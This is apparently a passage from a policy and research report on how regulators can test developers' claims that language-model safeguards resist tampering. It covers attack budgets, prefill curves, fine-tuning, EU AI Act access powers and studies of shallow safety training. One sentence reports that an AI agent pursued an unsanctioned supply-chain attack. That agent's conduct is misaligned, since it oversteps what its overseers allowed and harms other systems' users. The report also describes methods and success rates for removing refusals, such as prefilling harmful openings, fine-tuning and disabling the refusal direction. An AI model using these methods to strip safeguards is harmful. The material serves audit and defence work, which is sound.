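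Released weights are a much harder case because, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains, access controls and monitoring can't apply to a model that anyone can download and modify. The same is true of a stolen model, so a developer that keeps its weights private should state whether its claim covers theft. The claim must name the kinds of tampering it covers. The safeguards in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also failed when testers removed the internal direction associated with refusal, a method that requires no training. A claim restricted to fine-tuning can therefore be true of a model whose safeguards anyone can remove more easily another way.

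A model that acts as an agent can do harm without writing a harmful answer. In October 2026 AISI published an investigation of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other systems depend on). The StrongREJECT score grades written answers, so it would not register such conduct. A claim about an agent has to list the actions the agent must not take and the tools and permissions it will have. The agent setting can overlap with any of the other three, since an agent may run on open weights or on a version tuned by a customer.

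The table matches these settings to the five senses of "shallow".

| Sense of "shallow" | Prompts only | Fine-tuning service | Released or stolen weights | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training changed only the first words of answers | Prefill the answer, if the service allows it | Prefill again after a customer's training | Prefill the answer | Start the agent partway through a harmful task |
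| Safety depends on a few weights or one direction | No direct test, as users can't reach the internals | No direct test, for the same reason | Disable those parts and measure harm again | If the weights are available, disable those parts and score the agent's actions |
| The ability remains but is suppressed | Ask for it in many disguised ways | Try to restore it with data the service accepts | Compare relearning speed with a model that never had the ability | Set tasks that require the ability |
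| Further training undoes safety | Retest whenever the developer updates the model | Train on harmless data, and on harmful data that passes the checks | Train on harmful data up to the attack budget | Train on ordinary agent tasks, then score actions |
| Safety fails in situations training didn't cover | Use new, reworded and very long requests | Put such requests to the customer's version | Put them to the model without the developer's filters | Run simulated tasks with tools |

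### Comparison models

A low harm score can have causes other than good safeguards. To rule these out, an auditor needs up to three other versions of the model.

Testing the base model shows how often it gave harmful answers before the developer fine-tuned it. If it gives them no more often than the finished model, safety training may not be the reason the finished model's rate is low. But base models often score low on tests of harmfulness because they follow instructions badly. Before any tampering, the Mistral-7B base model scored 0.31 on StrongREJECT and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.64. Hossain and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the base model's poor instruction-following.

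A version of the model trained without refusals, often called "helpful-only", gives a better idea of what the model could do without its safeguards. If this version also gives useless answers to dangerous questions, the finished model's low score may be due more to a lack of knowledge than to its safeguards.

The undefended version has had ordinary safety training but not the special defence meant to make the model tamper-resistant. Its score shows whether an attack was strong enough to be a fair test. If the attack barely affects the undefended version, a low score for the defended one is little evidence that the defence works. Hossain and colleagues deliberately weakened one attack and tuned a defence's settings against it, which cut the StrongREJECT score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after the attack from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in that experiment scored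 at least 0.82. If a developer reported only the 0.22, the defence would look fairly good.

The undefended version also exposes defences that work by damaging the model. Che and colleagues scored methods for removing dangerous knowledge with

$$S=\frac{[K(M)-K(M')]-[U(M)-U(M')]}{K(M)-K_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $M$ is the original model, $M'$ the treated one, $K$ accuracy on dangerous biology questions, $U$ general ability, and $K_{\text{chance}}$ the accuracy of random guessing, here 0.25. Perfect removal scores 1. A method called TAR cut $K$ from 0.70 to 0.28, and even the best tampering attack brought it back only to 0.36, the lowest figure for any of the eight methods. But $U$ fell from about 0.65 to 0.27, so the score is (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45, or 0.09. Representation rerouting, which did little damage to general ability, scored 0.96, but tampering brought its $K$ back to 0.66.

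A utility floor set from the defended model's own score would miss the damage TAR did, because it happened before the test began. The claim therefore needs a second floor, set from the undefended model's score, to limit how much ability the defence itself may remove. The undefended model must also be the same as the defended one in every other respect. Dahlgren and Muhamed rated one defended Llama 3 model slightly above an undefended baseline, 0.321 to 0.316 on their measure of tamper resistance. A gap that small can't be attributed to the defence, because the baseline was Llama 3.1, a different release.

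### Safety cases

A regulator also needs an argument that connects the test results to a decision. Engineers call this a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI regulators use them to check whether developers meet safety requirements.

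*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI and elsewhere, sets out a safety case for an imaginary developer that offers an assistant through an API. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from a class of risks above a threshold. Three narrower claims support it: the assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along a single known pathway, the safeguards and the company's procedures keep the risk on this pathway below the threshold, and the safeguards will stay in place. Further claims and evidence support these, such as the claim that the red team, the people paid to get around the safeguards, is more skilled than the novices it stands in for.

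The red team measures how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only version gives. The developer then converts the delay into risk:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{pre}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

Here $r$ is the number of harmful requests, $Q$ the number a novice makes per day, and $E(r)$ the extra time spent evading safeguards. $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the chances of success after a given time, without and with safeguards. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and asks for 5 a day. Without safeguards this takes 20 days. If evasion adds 30 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. The developer combines this with an estimate of how many novices would persist that long. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this link between measurements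 and thresholds as the main contribution, because a test result can then determine whether a model is released. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say it is hard to apply where a few requests could do great harm.

It also can't support releasing open weights. The argument assumes that the developer can fix or restrict the assistant within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold, and that outsiders can't remove the safeguards. Neither assumption holds after a release, so the argument would have to rely much more on tamper resistance or on the assistant lacking dangerous knowledge.

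Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases rely too much on tests of the finished product. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because test planes didn't crash. Without evidence about such decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer has built. Precise wording makes rubber-stamping harder but doesn't solve this problem. There is also no agreed way to word the top claim. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list this among the open problems. A claim about tamper resistance is easier to define, because it can be one of the narrower claims that support the top one.

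### An example claim

Imagine that the developer of an open-weight model signs this statement:

> After any fine-tuning of up to 1,000 steps that lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its original value, the model's mean StrongREJECT score is at most 0.20.

With $H$ for the mean StrongREJECT score, $U$ for the MMLU-Pro score, $M$ for the released model and $M_a$ for the model after fine-tuning run $a$, the claim is that

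$$U(M_a)\ge 0.9\,U(M)\;\Rightarrow\;H(M_a)\le 0.20\quad\text{for every run } a \text{ of at most 1,000 steps.}$$

One run that breaks the rule refutes the claim, but failed attacks, however many, only make it more credible. The claim is ambitious, given that all of Hossain and colleagues' models exceeded 0.74.

The parties still need to settle some details in writing. The 10% is relative, so a model that starts at 50% on MMLU-Pro is allowed to fall to 45%, not 40%. A step can use 8 training examples or 64, which changes the budget eightfold. The parties must also agree on the harmful requests and the judge. They should consider a limit for each topic, because a model that complied fully on one topic in six and refused everything else would average 0.17 and pass. The claim doesn't cover tampering other than fine-tuning.

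Suppose an auditor finds a 600-step run that raises the StrongREJECT score to 0.55 and lowers MMLU-Pro from 50% to 47%. The loss is 6% of the original score, which is small enough for the run to count, so the claim is false. If the claim had been vaguer, the developer could have disputed that the run refuted it.

If the claim had been "the model is highly resistant to fine-tuning", the developer could have replied that undefended models reach 0.85, so a score of 0.55 shows high resistance. If the score had also been 0.85, the developer could still have defended the claim by pointing out that the attack took 600 steps.

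"The safeguards withstand realistic attacks" is no better, because the developer can call any attack that succeeds unrealistic.

A third wording, "extensive testing found no fine-tuning that removed the safeguards and left the model useful", describes the developer's own past tests, so it stays true whatever the auditor finds. It also sets no minimum utility, so the developer could call even a three-point loss on MMLU-Pro serious damage. TAR's developers had tested it against 28 attacks, most of them variations on fine-tuning, and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues then made it fail by changing only the random seed.

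## What a regulator can demand: legal powers and access

An auditor must be able to fine-tune a model to refute a claim about 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model. When the developer keeps the weights private, the auditor needs either the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access. The European Union has been able to use such a power since 2 August 2026. California and New York have mainly required developers to publish information, and the American and British government testing bodies depend on developers' cooperation.

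### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the providers of these models (usually their developers) to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to mitigate the risks. The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, could not enforce them until August 2026. In a question-and-answer page, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if dialogue is not enough.

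The mildest formal power is to request documents. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the records that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. An auditor could use this power to obtain the results of every fine-tuning test the developer ran on its safeguards, including the ones that went badly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, since the Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about the models.

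Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do so to check compliance if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but the article doesn't mention weights.

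The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists kinds of access the Commission can demand, including access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can access, and the provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. In comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that listing such kinds of access underpins the Commission's ability to detect systemic risks.

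The regulation does not mention fine-tuning, so a developer could argue that access to weights allows a regulator to inspect them but not retrain them. This argument looks weak, because the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission must specify the tools, components and conditions in its decision anyway, and it would avoid a dispute by including permission to fine-tune, the number of runs and the comparison models.

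A regulator may find it harder to get access to the comparison models. The regulation covers the elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" that the evaluation needs, which arguably include a base model or a helpful-only version. But an undefended version may never have existed, and the power to access a model does not obviously include the power to make the developer train another one.

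The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement is sensible, but it may disadvantage some of the most experienced testers, because developers are the main customers for testing.

If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request mitigation measures. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation permits, on preliminary evidence of an infringement, interim measures that include keeping a model off the market. A recall would achieve little for an open-weight model, since copies would remain on other people's computers.

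Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

Refuting a provider's claim does not by itself prove an infringement. Suppose the Office's testers find the 600-step run that raises a model's StrongREJECT score to 0.55. The AI Act sets no limit on that score, so the Commission would still have to show that the provider had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. If the provider had made the claim in reply to a formal request, it might also be liable for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

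### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

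Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It sent these questions to only some developers of the most advanced models, because it was already in close contact with the others.

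The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP news agency story, reports that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. Euractiv, however, reports that those 30 or so companies were asked about copyright, and that the safety questions were separate. These reports therefore don't establish that the Commission questioned 30 companies about safety.

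None of the reported questions was about whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. The question about outside evaluators comes closest, since their access determines whether they could find out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. All of this is information-gathering, which falls far short of testing a model.

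Staffing may be one constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), a news article, reports that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. The Commission's question-and-answer page confirms the date enforcement began and the 3% maximum fine, but on resources it states only that the Office has established the necessary "structures and competencies". By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

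### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't listed. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

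The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (Measure 5.1). What counts as sufficient depends partly on how the developer releases the model. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test this robustness with at least state-of-the-art techniques. They must consider whether anyone has circumvented or disabled the safeguards, and how likely the safeguards are to become more or less effective.

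The more a developer relies on its safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be. A developer needs little evidence that its model would refuse if it argues that the model lacks the biological knowledge to help make a weapon, but it needs much more if it concedes that the model has this knowledge and relies on refusals for safety.

Appendix 3.2 also includes fine-tuning, but as a way to draw out a model's full capabilities so that the developer doesn't underestimate them. The developer must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. Such a test may start from a helpful-only version that has no refusals to remove, so it can show how dangerous the model would be without safeguards but not how hard they are to remove.

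The Code requires robustness to further fine-tuning when it is a deliberate attack, but it gives no pass mark for "sufficiently" and sets no attack budget or utility floor. It also mentions fine-tuning attacks only as an example of adversarial pressure. A developer that offers only a chat window could reasonably argue that the pressure that matters is jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model could hardly argue this, because its users can fine-tune the model as they like.

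The Code doesn't mention customers who accidentally weaken a model's safeguards through harmless fine-tuning, so any requirement to guard against this is at most implied. But developers must consider whether their safeguards will become less effective. They must also update their reports to the AI Office if further training materially changes the model's behaviour and undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. An auditor could argue from these provisions that a company selling fine-tuning as a service should test for such accidents.

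All these duties concern systemic risks. The Code requires every signatory to assess four: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must consider hateful and violent content when they look for further risks, but they need not conclude that it is systemic. Much of the evidence on how preference tuning suppresses swearing and insults therefore concerns behaviour that the Code may not cover.

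The Code does not prohibit open-weight releases. It lists keeping the weights private at first as one possible safeguard, and it treats both the release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as potential sources of risk. The duty to protect weights against theft ends when the developer publishes them, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

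Independent evaluators have a larger role here than in most AI rules. Before release, both the signatory's own staff and qualified outsiders must evaluate the model. The outside evaluation isn't required if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one with an accepted risk assessment, or if the signatory searches for evaluators and can't find any. The signatory chooses the evaluator but must explain the choice to the AI Office.

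In Appendix 3.4, Samwald and colleagues say that what evaluators receive should include, as appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and the model's activations and gradients (numbers that show how a small change to each weight or input would change the result). They consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Access can be through an API, so it need not include the ability to fine-tune. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

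### Duties to publish in the United States and the UK

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

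SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could apply to a developer that advertised tamper resistance it knew its model lacked. But the act gives no state body a power like the one in Article 92 to demand the model and test it. If a developer's framework promises fine-tuning tests, California can penalise it for not running them, but can't use the act to repeat the tests with better data.

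New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models. When the Commerce Department renamed the center in June 2025, it said CAISI would work with companies through voluntary agreements. NIST's draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is also voluntary.

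The UK's AISI is in much the same position. It has tested many leading models, and probably has more practical experience of doing so than the EU's AI Office, but no statute requires a developer to hand over a model. A developer can refuse fine-tuning access, or offer it on condition that the results stay private.

These differences matter less for open-weight models, which any regulator with enough computing power could evaluate, as CAISI did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But downloading the weights doesn't provide the training records or an undefended version, so a legal power to request information is still useful.

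### Levels of access and what each permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains why a power to send prompts is not enough. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and outside-the-box access adds information such as training data, documentation and the developer's test results.

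Even a long search with prompts can miss a model's worst answers. Gradients make the search more efficient by indicating which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. Black-box access can also hide where a safeguard is, because a refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. The difference matters much more to an auditor of released weights than to a user, because the weights come without the filter. Experiments by Che and colleagues also suggest that an auditor who can retrain the model can tell more reliably whether an ability is absent or suppressed than one who can only send prompts.

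| Access | Tests it permits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reworded, disguised and very long requests, agent tasks, and prefills if the interface allows them | No test of the weights or internal activity |
| Fine-tuning service | Harmless training, and harmful training that passes the data checks | The developer controls the training method and can block data |
| Activations and gradients | Searches for directions or neurons linked to refusal, and stronger searches for prompts that defeat it | Read-only access can't show what happens when a part is disabled |
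| Full weights | Any training up to the attack budget, disabling parts, and comparison with the base model if it is available | No record of what the model learned from, and no control model |

Regulators negotiating access can easily miss the difference between reading a model's activations and changing them. Lee and colleagues could find toxic neurons in GPT-2 by reading its internals, but Yang and colleagues had to copy activations from one model into another to find out how much such neurons mattered. An auditor repeating the second experiment would need access to both models and permission to alter one while it runs.

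If the data filter on a developer's fine-tuning service rejects a harmful dataset, the auditor has tested the filter but not the model's weights. Testing with the filter on is right for a safety claim about the whole service. If the claim also covers stolen weights, the auditor needs the filter turned off, because a thief could fine-tune the model without it.

The access a regulator demands should depend on the claim being checked. If the claim is only about how the model responds to prompts, an auditor can refute it with a prompt and doesn't need the full weights. Demanding more than that may waste time and create risk.

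### Developers' objections

The most serious objection is security. Once someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the developer can't recover it, and every additional place that stores the weights is another target for thieves. The Code states that deeper access for evaluators can put a model's security at risk, and it requires protective measures. This is a good reason not to send a leading model's weights to a small government office if there is another way to test the model.

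Developers also worry about trade secrets. Weights, training data and internal test results can reveal methods that were expensive to develop, and an expert who sees them may later work for a competitor. The implementing regulation requires the experts who test the model to maintain security protocols and professional secrecy. It does not require them to report later jobs with the company or a competitor, although outside advisers who see the Commission's unredacted file during a case must report such jobs for three years after the investigation.

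The objection about cost is weaker, at least for computing. Consider 1,000 training steps, each with 64 examples of 500 tokens, which makes 32 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so for a model that uses a trillion parameters on every token, one run needs

$$6\times10^{12}\times3.2\times10^{7}\approx1.9\times10^{20}\ \text{operations.}$$

This is about 0.002% of the AI Act's $10^{25}$ threshold, and 500 runs would need about 1% of it. The hardware is a bigger problem. Fine-tuning all the weights commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which for this model means 16 terabytes, or 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The developer's engineers would also have to prepare the system and help the auditors use it. LoRA needs much less memory, but an auditor can't test a claim about "any fine-tuning" with LoRA alone.

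A common answer to all three objections is to test the model on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues suggest secure on-site access, or an interface that lets auditors run white-box tests but not copy the weights. The Code lists on-site access and developer-supplied hardware among the acceptable arrangements for evaluators after release. The auditors bring their test data and code, run them on isolated computers and take away only the results. The weights stay on the developer's premises, and the regulator doesn't need to own 200 expensive chips.

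This arrangement gives the developer some control over its own audit. If the developer can see the test data, it can train the next version to pass. The implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission require a provider to turn off logging of the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. But the developer's security staff rely on logs to detect theft. A workable compromise would be to log any data leaving the isolated machines but not the auditors' prompts, training data or results.

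The auditors also need to confirm that they have the right model. They can compute a cryptographic hash of the weight files, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with a hash the developer recorded at release. They can also send the same prompts to the test copy and the public service and compare the responses. Small differences may come from compression, which companies often use to run models more cheaply, but the developer should explain large ones.

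If a developer refuses even on-site testing, the Commission could fine it for failing to provide access. CAISI and AISI cannot impose a comparable penalty and could only report that nobody had tested the claim independently.

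## Testing whether safety reaches past the first words of an answer

An auditor without the weights can test whether a model's safety extends beyond the opening of its answers if the interface accepts prefills. With access to the base model too, the auditor can measure how much tuning changed the model's predictions at each token. Qi and colleagues used both methods on chat models from 2023 and 2024. Their results are the main evidence that safety training can be shallow in the narrowest sense, changing little beyond the first few tokens.

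### A few words of refusal

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". To see how much safety such phrases could produce alone, Qi and colleagues placed them at the start of the base models' answers. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions when it wrote its own openings. Starting its answers with "I cannot" cut this to 16.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" cut it to 2.1%. The longer phrase cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

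A base model can do this because people in its pretraining text who begin by declining a request seldom go on to fulfil it. These results show that opening with a refusal is nearly enough to keep an answer safe, but they don't show that developers' training changes only the opening. Testing that requires looking at what the tuned model does later in an answer.

### Comparing the models token by token

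Qi and colleagues paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer written by another model. They fed these answers to the tuned and base models and compared the two models' predictions at every position $t$:

$$D_t=\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_{<t}$ is the harmful answer up to that position, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This is the KL divergence again, computed one token at a time. Suppose that at the first position the tuned model gives refusal words a probability of 98% and the base model gives them 5%. If we lump all other words together, $D_1$ is about 2.84. If the probabilities twenty tokens later are 10% and 5%, the divergence is only 0.02.

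The auditor averages $D_t$ over the answers and plots it against $t$. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the curve was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Beyond those first tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned models predicted the next token much as the base models did.

Qi and colleagues warn that KL divergence doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, so a high value on this curve deep into an answer may reflect a change of style or even a change for the worse. A low value can also hide a large difference in behavior. If a tuned model has a 2% chance of breaking off at each token of a harmful answer, compared with 0.1% for the base model, the divergence is only about 0.04 at each position. But over 200 tokens, the tuned model breaks off 98% of the time and the base model 18%.

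An auditor can also run the comparison on harmless answers to see how much of the divergence comes from general chat training. If the developer has a helpful-only version of the model, using it in place of the base model removes most of the effect of chat training.

The position of the peak also depends on the answer's format. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding whether to answer it. The model's divergence from an unaligned version spreads across the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. This peak comes later than in Llama-2, but that alone does not show that the model would stop once it had started a harmful answer.

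### The prefill curve

The prefill test measures behaviour directly. The tester places the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer at the start of the model's response, lets the model continue and records the harmful-response rate $H(k)$:

$$H(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(x_i,\hat y_i),\qquad \hat y_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i,\,y_{i,\le k})$$

$N$ is the number of requests, $\hat y_i$ is the model's continuation, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. $H(0)$ is the rate for an ordinary request. The curve climbs steeply from there if safety is shallow, but stays low up to the greatest length tested if the model can recover from a bad start. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, five tokens (perhaps four words) raised the rate from zero to 42.1%, and 40 tokens raised it to 57.0%.

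The attack budget in a claim about depth therefore needs to specify the maximum prefill length, the source of the prefilled text, and the number of attempts. The judge should see only what the model wrote, because it could otherwise count the tester's text in a long prefill against the model.

### Why training favours the opening

The probability of a whole harmful answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cutting the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.0005 makes the answer a thousand times less likely, even if the other probabilities stay the same. Ordinary safety data do little to change the probabilities of later tokens. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers for SFT don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and that RLHF rarely produces such answers either.

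Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, argue that the training signal also weakens over the course of an answer. An early token is part of the context for every later one, so errors in predicting later tokens also adjust how the model processes the early positions, while the last token affects only its own prediction. They add that later tokens depend on longer chains of computation, which weaken the signal. This second argument is doubtful for transformers, because attention connects a token directly to any earlier one. The first is more plausible, but their charts show the models' output probabilities, not the size of the training signal.

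Those probabilities do fit the pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence between the tuned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 near the twentieth token. To see which words accounted for such differences, the team looked for "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does. The most frequent were line breaks, brackets and the end-of-text marker, with hardly any harmful words. A count of such tokens is weak evidence of danger by itself, because any two different models will produce some. This count also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so the change of release may explain part of the difference.

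Their intervention is more informative. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more than the tuned model did, in proportion to the gap between the two. After a four-token prefill, the rate of harmful responses fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most measures of general ability moved by less than two points. The penalty magnifies a difference that tuning had already made, so safety training must have made safer text more likely at later positions, but not by enough to change what the model wrote.

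### Training models to recover

The obvious remedy is to train models to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. The other half, they started with the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to refuse from there. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. They also trained versions with a lower limit on the length of the harmful opening, which makes it possible to check whether a model still refuses after longer openings than it saw in training.

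| Tokens prefilled | Original model | Trained on up to 5 | Trained on up to 25 | Trained on up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 30.6% | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 41.8% | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| 160 | 47.9% | 40.0% | 22.7% | 6.7% |

The model trained on up to five tokens looks excellent when tested at a depth of five tokens but poor at twenty. The version trained on up to 100 tokens did much better with little loss of usefulness, as its win rate against a reference model on general requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. A developer who knows the length of the auditor's prefills could train to just that length, so the auditor should keep some lengths secret and test well beyond the depth used in training.

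Recovery training helped less against attacks that work through the prompt. An automated search for adversarial wording succeeded on 18.4% of the instructions, down from 36.5%, and disguising requests as programming tasks succeeded on 53.5%, down from 82.5%.

Recovery training also protects less well against harmful text in the middle of an answer. Lyu and colleagues placed 50 tokens of harmful text partway through a refusal. Llama-2 with recovery training continued harmfully in 22.3% of cases, compared with 9.0% when the same amount of text came at the start. Training on these mid-answer cases cut the mid-answer rate to 3.4% but left the rate for ordinary prefills at 11.0%. For Gemma-2-9B, the same change in training raised the ordinary prefill rate from 13.5% to 18.1%. An auditor should therefore insert harmful text at several points in the answer, since how far safety extends from the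 start is only part of what makes it deep.

Bach and colleagues turned their penalty into a training method and tried it on newer models with longer prefills. The harmful-response rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen-3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Before this training, they had measured a rate of just 47.5% in Llama-3.1 with four-token prefills, so a developer could nearly halve the model's reported rate by testing it with shorter prefills.

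### Newer models

The problem has outlived the models in which Qi and colleagues described it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, extended prefills to as many as 2,500 tokens. At 25 tokens, refusal rates that had been close to 100% fell below 10% for several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 held out longer but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. A version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of requests after 500 tokens, depending on the test set, while the ordinary chat version refused at most 1.3%. (They counted a refusal only if a stock phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so these figures miss models that steer away from harm without one.)

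Zhang and colleagues also found that the models could still detect the harm in what they were writing. When the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to over 95%, even after 500 tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, a linear probe of the internal state at this marker flagged at least 99.7% of the harmful answers. After a prefill, then, the models seem to detect the harm but fail to stop. A developer can build these checks into its own service, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out.

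The largest study of prefills is by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on unambiguously harmful requests, trying 115 prefills for each. They counted a request as answered if two automated judges both rated the response to any attempt as strongly helpful. This measures the worst case, whereas $H(k)$ is an average for one kind of prefill. As a control, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, since repetition alone can get a model to answer a request it had refused. DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests in this control, so most of its failures needed no prefill.

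With prefills, the rate approached 100% for nearly all the recent large models and reached 75% even for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Within most model families, larger models did no better than smaller ones. These results are strong evidence against assuming that a newer or larger model has deeper safety, although they cover only open-weight models released by the end of 2025.

### Models that reason before answering

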